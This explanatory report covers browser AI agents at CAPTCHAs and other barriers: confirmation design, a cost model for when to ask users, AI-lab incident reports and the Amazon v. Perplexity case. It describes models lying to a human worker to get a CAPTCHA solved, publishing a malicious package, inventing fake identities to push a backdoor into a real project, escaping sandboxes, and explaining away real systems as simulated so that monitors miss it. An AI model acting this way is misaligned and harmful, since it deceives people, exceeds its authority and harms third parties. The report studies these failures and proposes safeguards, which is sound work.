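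The same thing could happen today. According to Browserbase's *What is a CAPTCHA solver?*, updated in August 2026, solving is on by default in every session, although developers can turn it off. Browserbase recommends it for workflows that both users and website owners authorize, but a default setting doesn't establish that the owner has agreed. OpenAI's main guide lists Browserbase among the services that can host an agent's browser. A developer who uses it can follow OpenAI's rule by telling the agent to ask before solving any CAPTCHA, and the user may still never be asked. If the agent is supposed to hand CAPTCHAs over to the user, the developer has to turn the solver off.

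A confirmation can also fail in the developer's code. When Gemini's safety system requires one, the application must ask the user and pass on the answer. Google's sample function for this step is a placeholder that displays the reason and always returns "CONTINUE", so an application that kept it would approve every such action without waiting for an answer. Google's terms forbid developers to bypass a required confirmation, but that does little to prevent this kind of accident.

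The page may also change after the user has approved a click. In OpenAI's example, the program checks that the click will land on the permitted button, and checks again just before clicking. If the button has moved, the program refuses to click.

Approval is harder to manage when the model writes scripts, as OpenAI recommends for GPT-6 Astra. One script can perform many actions, and a user who approves it may miss a line that accepts new terms of service. OpenAI therefore tells developers to enforce permissions inside the functions a script can call, so each sensitive step triggers its own check.

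A model's refusal to solve CAPTCHAs is not a reliable safeguard either. In a 2025 test described by Malwarebytes (2025), whether the model refused depended on how the user described the puzzle.

### The case for and against handover

The main argument for handing a CAPTCHA to the user is that it is meant to check for a person, and a person then solves it. If the agent solves it after the user confirms, the check still wrongly records the solver as human. A handover also lets the user see the page, including its address, and decide whether to continue. At a login, it can keep the password away from the model.

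The most common objection is that the user may not be there. People delegate tasks so they can do something else, and an agent that fetches bills on the first of each month may reach a CAPTCHA at 3 a.m. Waiting on the page doesn't help much, because the login session may expire before the user returns.

Developers can make these pauses less disruptive. OpenAI tells agents to complete as much safe work as possible before they pause, so an agent that is blocked on one of five bills can download the other four first. When ChatGPT's cloud browser could not yet sign in to websites, OpenAI designed it to stop at a step it didn't support and return the page for the user to review. This is a sensible default when the user is away, because the agent can report which bill is missing and the user can start a new session in the morning.

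A second objection is that people approve requests by habit, which South calls consent fatigue. This is a bigger problem for confirmations, which take one click, than for handovers, which take some effort. But users can also get used to solving any CAPTCHA the agent presents, including a fake one.

To limit the number of requests, the agent should, under OpenAI's guide, ask only when the next action requires it. It can group several well-defined actions into one request, but must not include vague future steps. In its help pages, OpenAI also tells users to check the website and recipient, the item or booking details, any change to a price or account, and the action itself before they confirm. A good request would contain all of this, so that the user doesn't have to look for it.

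Accessibility is the best argument for OpenAI's looser rule. An agent that hands a picture puzzle over to a blind user can leave them stuck. If the agent could solve the puzzle once the user confirms, it would be helping much as a sighted friend might, so solving a CAPTCHA is not always an abuse.

But the user's approval doesn't change what the site requires. The agent should first look for an alternative on the page, such as an audio challenge, and then help the user ask the supplier for the bill another way. Getting the bill may still take longer than it would for a sighted customer.

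### What a solved CAPTCHA permits

If the user solves the CAPTCHA on the electricity supplier's site and the agent then downloads the bill, the supplier might not accept this.

Having a person solve the CAPTCHA does not by itself make an agent's activity welcome to the site owner. Paid solvers are people, and they complete CAPTCHAs for software that then creates fake accounts, which site owners do not want.

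The bill case is different because the customer solves the puzzle and the agent fetches one document that belongs to them. If the supplier uses the CAPTCHA to make bulk abuse laborious, this respects its purpose, because a person has spent time on a single download. If the supplier wants no software in customers' accounts, the agent's access is still unwanted, even though the customer solved the puzzle. The page rarely makes clear which of these applies, but the site's terms may. If they forbid agents, the customer should do the rest themselves.

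If the site's terms don't settle whether an agent may continue after the user solves a CAPTCHA, the agent should do only what the user had in mind when solving it. For example, an agent asked to download last month's bill shouldn't collect ten years of bills because the session is still open. If another CAPTCHA appears as soon as the agent resumes, the site may have flagged the agent's behavior, although people sometimes get repeated challenges too. Often the simplest solution is for the user to click "Download" before handing back the browser, which takes a few seconds and leaves no automated step after the CAPTCHA.

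### Authority first, then cost

An agent can decide whether to continue by applying two tests in order:

1. Does it have the authority to take this step? If not, it stops or asks, however much time it would save by continuing.
2. If it does, would asking cost more than the risk of an error?

An agent has to check whether it has the authority to act before it weighs the time lost by asking, because that delay can seem to justify almost anything when the user is away. If the user is asleep and won't answer for eight hours, the agent would conclude that it should accept the terms or solve the CAPTCHA itself. The comparison also covers only the user's time and leaves out the interests of the site, which set the barrier for its own reasons.

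For the second test, suppose the user also pays for electricity in a flat they rent out, so the supplier's site lists two accounts. They asked for last month's bill without naming the property. The agent may open either account, but it could pick the wrong one. As an illustration, say that asking takes 2 minutes and sending the wrong bill to the user's accountant costs 60 minutes to sort out. If p is the chance of an error, continuing costs 60p minutes on average. It pays only if:

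60p < 2, which means p < 1/30

The agent should therefore continue only if the chance of an error is below 1 in 30, or about 3.3%. At 5%, continuing loses 3 minutes on average, so asking is better.

The same tests give different answers at other points in the task. All the figures here are illustrative, and asking again takes 2 minutes:

| Step | Authority? | Chance of error | Cost of an error | Average cost of continuing | Response |
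|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close an advert for paperless billing | Yes | 1 in 50 | 5 minutes | 0.1 minutes | Continue |
| Choose an account by guessing | Yes | 1 in 20 | 60 minutes | 3 minutes | Ask |
| Choose an account after checking the address on the bill | Yes | 1 in 100 | 60 minutes | 0.6 minutes | Continue |
| Accept new terms of service | No | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not relevant | Ask the user |
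| Get past a CAPTCHA | No | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not relevant | Hand over |
| Get past a block page | No | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not relevant | Stop and report |

The second and third rows involve the same choice. The agent can reduce the chance of an error by reading the address on the bill, which takes none of the user's time, so it should look for such evidence before asking the user.

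The threshold falls as errors become more serious. If a mistake would take 600 minutes to fix, the agent should continue only when the chance of an error is below 1 in 300. Some harms, such as a missed dose of medicine, can't sensibly be measured in minutes, and for those the developer should require confirmation.

Asking doesn't prevent every error, because the user may answer carelessly. If the user's answer is wrong with probability q, asking loses 2 + 60q minutes on average, and continuing loses less time when p is below 1/30 + q. With q at 2%, the threshold rises from about 3.3% to 5.3%. Requests are therefore less useful when users approve them out of habit, and a developer can do more about that by having the agent ask fewer, clearer questions than by letting it guess more often.

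Agents often report success after a failure, so their own confidence is a poor estimate of p. Developers should instead use error rates measured on similar tasks. In OpenAI's trial of Operator without safeguards, five of the 100 tasks ended in errors that were hard to reverse or potentially serious. That is more than 1 in 30, so with these illustrative numbers, one well-placed question per task would have been worth the user's time.

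## When agents push past barriers

An agent can have clear rules about when to stop and still carry on. An early example comes from a 2023 safety test described in OpenAI's report on GPT-4. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 lied and said it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA.

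The researchers, from the Alignment Research Center, suggested TaskRabbit to GPT-4, and a person carried out its steps on the website because the model had no browser. The test shows that GPT-4 would lie to get past a CAPTCHA, but not that it would have thought of hiring someone by itself.

In two incidents that became known in the summer of 2026, agents went much further without such help. Both involved Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model that Anthropic sells for cybersecurity work, and happened during tests of hacking ability. The model was supposed to attack something, so the incidents are limited evidence of how an agent that fetches bills would behave.

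### The malicious package

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first case. Mythos 5 was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Its instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look. The environment did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the environment.

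In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that numbers the model's actions from 0 to 1,881. The main events were these:

1. Around action 30, the model reached the real internet.
2. By action 69, it had decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. It expected the simulated target to install the package.
3. At action 81, it met the bot protection on PyPI's registration page and remarked that this "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it reasoned that publishing to the real PyPI would be an attack on real people and not okay. It then concluded that the internet was probably simulated, and continued.
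4. Until about action 560, it looked for an email account to register with, then for a phone number to open the email account, and then for money to pay for the phone number.
5. Around action 1,400, it got an account and published the package. Fifteen outside systems installed it.
6. One of those systems leaked its login details, and the model used them to open a security company's live database.

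PyPI removed the package within an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware, but anyone could have installed the package while it was public.

The model's reasons for doubting the evidence were poor. It did not recognise the genuine authorities that issued the websites' security certificates. It also took the computers' 2026 date as a sign that someone had staged the environment. When security scanners started installing its package, it treated them as scripted characters in the exercise.

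PyPI's checks greatly delayed the attack, with about 1,300 actions between the model's decision and its first package. They did not stop it, because the model had many hours and no limit on retries. The bot protection also gave the model accurate information about where it was. An agent that checked its instructions at that point would have found no permission to open an account.

### Did the model know?

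Anthropic's first report described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. In September, Anthropic revised this view and named two problems with the model itself. One was biased reasoning, in which the model read the evidence in whatever way justified continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task. Neither was entirely new, since Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) had noted in April that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, sometimes took worrying actions to get around obstacles.

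The best evidence of bias comes from comparing the model's judgments during the run with those of fresh copies. Anthropic showed the output of each action in the run to a fresh copy of Mythos 5 without any of the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly treated only three outputs, about 1%, as signs of a real system. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the rest.

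So the model could recognise the evidence, but something about the run kept it from doing so. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic asked the copies directly whether the output was real, while nobody asked the model during the run. The model had also read that it had no internet access, which gave it a reason to distrust the first signs that it did. That reason should have weakened as the signs accumulated, but the model became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. When Anthropic paused the run at different points and asked about this, the model acknowledged it in up to 88% of answers shortly after choosing its plan, about 15% by action 250, and close to zero when it published the package.

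The model also changed its answers when questioned. At action 81, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was continuing despite that chance, it lowered its estimate to 1% or 2% and said it would stop if it met an identity check that looked genuine. But in the actual run, it responded to a demand for a phone number by looking for one. Across many such exchanges, the model withdrew its admission of possible harm in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

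Recognising the danger did little to change the model's behaviour. Anthropic replayed the run from action 67 with extra evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only a plain statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package there. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload it in 22% of replays.

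These experiments are limited because a second model simulated the internet in longer replays and language models classified most of the results. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage. It also examined the model's internal activity for signs of hidden doubt, but considers those results inconclusive on their own. The evidence points more to biased reasoning than to deliberate dishonesty.

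### What made the agents stop

Anthropic also tested whether a reminder of the task's limits would stop the model. The reminder said that only the systems and accounts named in the task were in scope. The researchers inserted it shortly before a harmful action, with up to three of the model's own turns in between:

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
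|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect: a few turns of the model's own activity can outweigh an instruction. It found the same pattern in two other incidents. The replays started deep inside an attack, so an agent on an ordinary task may well respond better. Still, the result suggests that a rule at the start of a long task is not enough. A user might tell an agent to stop at any CAPTCHA, and the agent might not reach one until 40 actions later. The agent's software could repeat the rule whenever a barrier appears, but even the most recent reminder failed in one replay in ten, so reminders cannot replace a block in code.

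In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with almost the same name. It recognised that the website was real, but assumed that the site was part of the exercise because it was reachable. It then downloaded users' data and deleted an account without permission.

In replays, Opus 4.7 interacted with the real company's site about 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed the company had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced the figure to about 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read the site. A firmer note in the user's turn reduced it to zero. The model did respond to refusals, so a website that states its rules clearly may stop some agents that would otherwise treat access as permitted.

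The wording of the question also mattered. Opus 4.7 said yes in 75% of answers when asked whether it was authorized, but when asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's system, it conceded every time that it had none. Developers can therefore require an agent to name who gave permission and what that person allowed, which leaves less room for a convenient assumption than a yes-or-no question does.

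Agents also need an acceptable way to give up. In the third incident, a research model lost contact with its target when the target was shut down as part of the exercise, and went on to attack an unrelated company. Anthropic replayed this, giving the model a command to end the task and promising no penalty for using it. In every replay, the model quit within four turns of the target disappearing. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to end its own impossible task, but a software fault kept the command from working. The model then broke into someone else's system.

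An agent that fetches bills should be able to finish its task by reporting that the site refused access. If the software treats the task as finished only when a file has been downloaded, the agent has a reason to keep trying.

Anthropic now expects organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to confirm that a task is solvable, watch the run live, and state what is in and out of scope (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It also expects them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. If a claim turns out to be false, as it did for Mythos 5, the model no longer has a clear limit, whereas an instruction would still apply.

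### The fake identities

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident between July 25 and 28, 2026. It was running seven models on simulated company networks and had given them internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

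In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent wrongly concluded that a GitHub project was connected to the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the project and invented several people to help get it accepted, one of whom claimed to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the agent kept this up for 34 hours.

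A student in Texas, Sinan Can Demir, noticed the malicious code and warned the project's maintainer. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Demir did not realise AI agents were writing the replies, and told Reuters that the two accounts' objections had caused some self-doubt. Demir then tested the code and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but notes that the outcome depended on people being alert rather than on any technical barrier.

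CAPTCHAs did little to prevent any of this. The Mythos 5 agent failed GitHub's CAPTCHA when it tried to open accounts, then kept trying until it found a way in without one. GPT-5.6 Sol passed four CAPTCHAs while registering with six internet services, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Benchmark scores for single puzzles are a poor guide to whether CAPTCHAs will stop an agent like this, because it can respond to a failed CAPTCHA by looking for another way in.

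At first the agent ruled out one method because causing real-world harm was "completely off the table", according to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*. Later in the run, it wrote that the consequences were genuine because this was the real GitHub, but still carried on with the attack.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did in 1 of 35 (about 3%). These counts are not enough to tell how much more often Mythos 5 behaves this way than other models. AISI does not present them as a comparison, and the two models may not have worked under the same conditions. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them.

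### The October follow-ups

AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the UK incident on October 23. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how much evidence it would take to make the model stop. When a run becomes very long, the agent's software replaces the earlier record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the agent continue in a simulated environment or asked it about the situation.

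After about four additions, the model said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the task's limits. But it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%. The researchers point out that a developer would normally put such a rule in the instructions, where it might work better than in a summary.

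Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than the other models for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file was no evidence either way. All the reasons that the researchers classed as clearly invalid supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, whereas random mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion.

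Six of the seven models in this experiment, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The gap between their answers and their actions was smaller when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Developers therefore have to test what an agent does at a barrier, because they can't rely on its answers about what it would do.

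Anthropic found that timing made a large difference, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays, but in 13% when a warning in its notes said beforehand that it might harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real.

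AISI's additions had no such effect, probably because they came when the agent had already planned the attack and was about to submit the code. The same difference in timing may explain why other models did better in Anthropic's replays. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three of them began the attack in 0% to 13% of replays. Both results support putting a check before a browser agent's first attempt to get past a barrier, because by the fifth attempt the agent's notes describe the barrier as the next thing to solve.

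### How much the test conditions explain

The test conditions may partly explain these incidents. The testers had turned off the filters that normally block hacking and had told the models to break into something. Some of the tasks were also faulty. Mythos 5's instructions in the first incident made a false claim about internet access. In the UK incident, the instructions in some runs wrongly implied that the intended solution was off limits, which made the task very hard or impossible to solve within the rules. People don't normally use browser agents under these conditions, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

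The reply is right that neither the incidents nor the replay figures show how many everyday tasks end with an agent pushing past a barrier. Anthropic's filters would also have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and at an early stage, because the instructions themselves described an attack.

It is less convincing as an explanation of the models' behavior. Other models in the same replays attacked far less often, so the conditions alone did not determine the result. AISI reports that in some runs the agent went beyond its limits even though it had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended. Anthropic said in October that the underlying failures were "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents like these", according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

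Impossible tasks also aren't unusual on the web. If an electricity supplier blocks agents, an agent can't download the bill within the rules, however good its instructions are. Filters designed to detect hacking may not help, because opening an account under a false name or ticking an "I'm not a robot" box doesn't look like a cyberattack.

Some models also push past boundaries outside hacking exercises, though not every capable model does. In a test closer to everyday work, Anthropic gave models ordinary programming and data tasks that they could not complete without crossing the boundary of their sandbox, the closed environment they were supposed to stay in. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, Claude Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

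Checking each action would have helped more in some cases than in others. Anthropic's coding product has an automatic mode in which a separate classifier can deny an action before the agent takes it. The classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because the research model's run looked like a normal exercise. Mythos 5 often tried something similar after a denial, so software that blocks attempts to cross a barrier should also count them and bring in the user after a few, as Anthropic's does after three denials in a row.

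Monitoring is weaker when it relies on the agent's own explanations. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews runs after they finish, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. But the same monitor would have caught the research model mainly because that model had written about the harm it was causing. A developer would do best to review the actions both with and without the reasoning.

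### Training and newer models

Anthropic did not find a single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but some of its findings about the model's training directly concern websites. In a small set of computer-use tasks, a flaw in the task made the intended solution unavailable. The model then tried things such as guessing large numbers of passwords, resetting the passwords of other accounts, or getting around logins and warnings, and justified them by saying that the site was only a simulation. In one case it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway.

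This happened in about 0.025% of training episodes, and the sites really were simulated. But a model can't always distinguish a simulated site from a real one. If it has learned that it may bypass login pages in simulations, mistaking one real page for a simulated one is enough to do damage.

Anthropic also regrets its choice between two versions of Mythos 5. Training for one included early versions of tasks with a legitimate obstacle, in which the model earned a reward only for accepting that it could not finish. Training for the other left these tasks out and penalised unnecessary questions to the user. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. In a later experiment, the company continued training a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 with a wider range of such tasks. The copy's average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where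 10 is the worst, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

The two release candidates differed in more than one way, so comparing them doesn't show how much the penalty for questions mattered. But they show a commercial pressure that also applies to browser agents. People notice when an agent interrupts them, but rarely notice when it accepts a refusal it might have got around.

Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the task's limits, and counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or deceiving a person. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, which are both newer. The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had rates of 21% and 22%, so Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier than a stage in a steady improvement.

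These rates are probably higher than they would be in real use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also acted harmfully only after correctly concluding that the environment was simulated, which is less alarming than if they had attacked people they believed to be real. However, Mythos 5 wrongly reached the same conclusion on the real internet, so the correct guesses in the test are only partly reassuring.

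METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a separate incident in July 2026, in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August it reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic later built a simplified simulation of the attack. None of its eight regular models carried it out, but a version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained on tasks it could cheat on did so in 38% of runs. This supports the idea that rewarding shortcuts in training makes a model more willing to break rules elsewhere. METR is also due to review the Claude incidents, and Anthropic and AISI have agreed to share their records with it.

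In the latest results, Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, used login details or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to a Help Net Security report that month. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Järviniemi and colleagues faced a similar problem with Claude Opus 5.5, which never attacked in their replays, perhaps in part because it suspected that they were testing its conduct. An agent on an electricity supplier's website has less reason to suspect a test, so developers also need records of what their agents do at real barriers.

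## Law and terms of service

If a website's owner objects to an agent, three parties might be legally responsible: the user who set the task, the developer who built the agent, and the browser host, a company that runs the agent's browser on its own servers. The leading US case, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, is a dispute over the AI browser Comet. It centres on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against unauthorised access to computers. An appeals court sided with Perplexity in August 2026, but only on part of the CFAA and its California counterpart. Website owners have other legal options, including their terms of service, which are a site's contract with its users.

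### Amazon's objection to Comet

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer, as Chrome does. Its optional agent, the Assistant, can search Amazon for products and place orders through the user's account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). After the release, Amazon tried to keep Comet out with technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, but neither worked, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

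Amazon particularly objected that the agent did not identify itself. Browsers send websites a user-agent string, a short text that names the browser. Perplexity could have used this string to show when the Assistant was active, but declined because Amazon could then have blocked the agent. Amazon claimed that Comet disguised itself as Google Chrome, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

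Amazon sued on November 4, 2025, under the CFAA and California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* lists what a company must prove to win a CFAA claim like Amazon's. The defendant must have:

1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. without authorization or beyond what was authorized,
3. and so obtained information
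4. from a protected computer, which includes practically any computer connected to the internet,
5. causing losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser had entered password-protected accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. By this reasoning, a customer cannot authorize an agent to enter their account if the site refuses. The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, put it on hold during Perplexity's appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon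 for Now* (2026).

### Why the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon

On August 4, the Ninth Circuit vacated (cancelled) the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to consider whether AI agents may legally access websites for their users, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. The three judges based their decision on the first item in the list above and found that Perplexity probably had not accessed Amazon's computers at all.

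Their reasoning depends on which computers communicate with each other:

1. The user's browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the user's browser, which sends any new request to Amazon.

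Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Amazon's expert conceded there were no direct requests from Perplexity, according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*.

Amazon countered in a filing that even if the traffic passes through the user's computer, the agent exists on Perplexity's system and does the sending and receiving, according to MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025). Perplexity compared the Assistant to ordinary browser features that act for the user, such as filling in a saved address, according to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026). At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested another comparison, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity enters. He added that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy", according to Stockopedia.

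The court rejected Amazon's argument in two steps. First, the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States* described access as entering a computer system or a part of one, and the court found that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's servers by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. Second, the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the court attributed the access to the user who used it.

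The second step does not settle much by itself, because Amazon's case didn't require the Assistant to be a person. A company can also access a computer through software. The harder question is whose tool the Assistant is when the user chooses the task but Perplexity's servers determine the clicks. In answering it, the court relies heavily on the fact that the user's browser makes the connection.

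The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA applies in both civil and criminal cases, so a broad reading in Amazon's lawsuit could have exposed users to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. The court thought Congress was unlikely to have intended this.

California's law defines access more broadly, but the court reached the same result because it too concerns the person who accesses a computer or causes the access. The other injunction factors also favoured Perplexity. Amazon complained that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, but the court found this harm abstract and expected users to blame the Assistant for it. The court also found Amazon's evidence of security risks limited.

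### How the case differs from Power Ventures

Amazon had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website that let people manage several social networks in one place. It accessed users' Facebook accounts with their permission and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held it liable under the CFAA despite the users' permission.

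In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the court found two differences from the earlier Power Ventures case. Power Ventures' own systems caused messages to be sent on Facebook without passing through a user's computer. The earlier court had also focused on authorization and assumed that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

The judges also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 district court case about a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to the user. That court found the extension did not access Facebook's servers. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged that the Assistant does more than collect data passively, but in both cases the software maker's own servers did not contact the website.

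*Power Ventures* is still good law, and it matters for agents that run on remote servers. OpenAI's cloud browser and the browsers Browserbase hosts connect to websites without going through the user's computer. Cooley warns that such designs carry greater legal risk. An agent that downloads an electricity bill could therefore expose its developer to a CFAA claim if it runs on a rented server but not if it runs on the customer's laptop, even if it makes the same clicks.

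This gives developers an awkward incentive to choose the design that makes it hardest for a site to distinguish the agent from the customer.

### What the court left open

The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Their ruling covers only the meaning of "access" under the two computer laws, and only the Assistant's use of Amazon on the evidence so far. Because they were reviewing a temporary order, they judged only which side was likely to win.

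The judges did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. They also left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might count as accessing a site, and whether Perplexity could be liable under tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract. In a footnote, they added that Amazon can still regulate access through its user terms.

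The ruling may have a downside for those users, because if they are the ones who access Amazon, Amazon might try to sue them instead. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, raises this possibility in comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The judges' concern about criminal liability suggests they would be reluctant to allow such a CFAA claim, but they did not rule it out.

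### The case since August

Amazon asked for a rehearing on August 18. It argued that the judges had failed to defer to Chesney's findings of fact and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, according to MLex (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on September 10.

The lawsuit continued before the district court. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. The appeals court's conclusion about access may not hold if the facts about Comet differ from those it relied on.

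At a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Such a claim would avoid one of Amazon's earlier problems because it concerns people rather than a tool. By December 1, the judge had dismissed part of the amended complaint but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, though Amazon still has to prove them (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

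### User choice against the site's control

Perplexity's best argument is that customers may use whatever software they like to reach their own accounts. A person who finds Amazon's website tiring or hard to use can have an assistant compare products and place the order. The assistant sees only what the customer could see. If accessing accounts after Amazon refused permission violated a hacking law, Amazon could decide which companies' assistants its customers may use.

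Amazon has a commercial interest in that decision. Perplexity told the court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and show users more advertising (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Perplexity said elsewhere that agents "don't have eyeballs" for those ads. The Ninth Circuit thought that an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

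*Amazon plant Produktdatenbank aus fremden Shopdaten* (etailment, 2026) relays a report, based on an internal planning draft, that Amazon is building a product database with information its crawler would gather from other retailers' websites. It is unclear whether Amazon will go ahead. The plan weakens any suggestion that Amazon objects to automation in general, but it doesn't show that Amazon's legal position is inconsistent, because collecting product information is different from entering a customer's account.

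Some supporters of Perplexity's position worry more about research than shopping. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* argues that computer crime laws should not penalise tools that automate people's access to their own information. Journalists and researchers use such tools to study online platforms, and a broad reading of the CFAA would put them at risk too.

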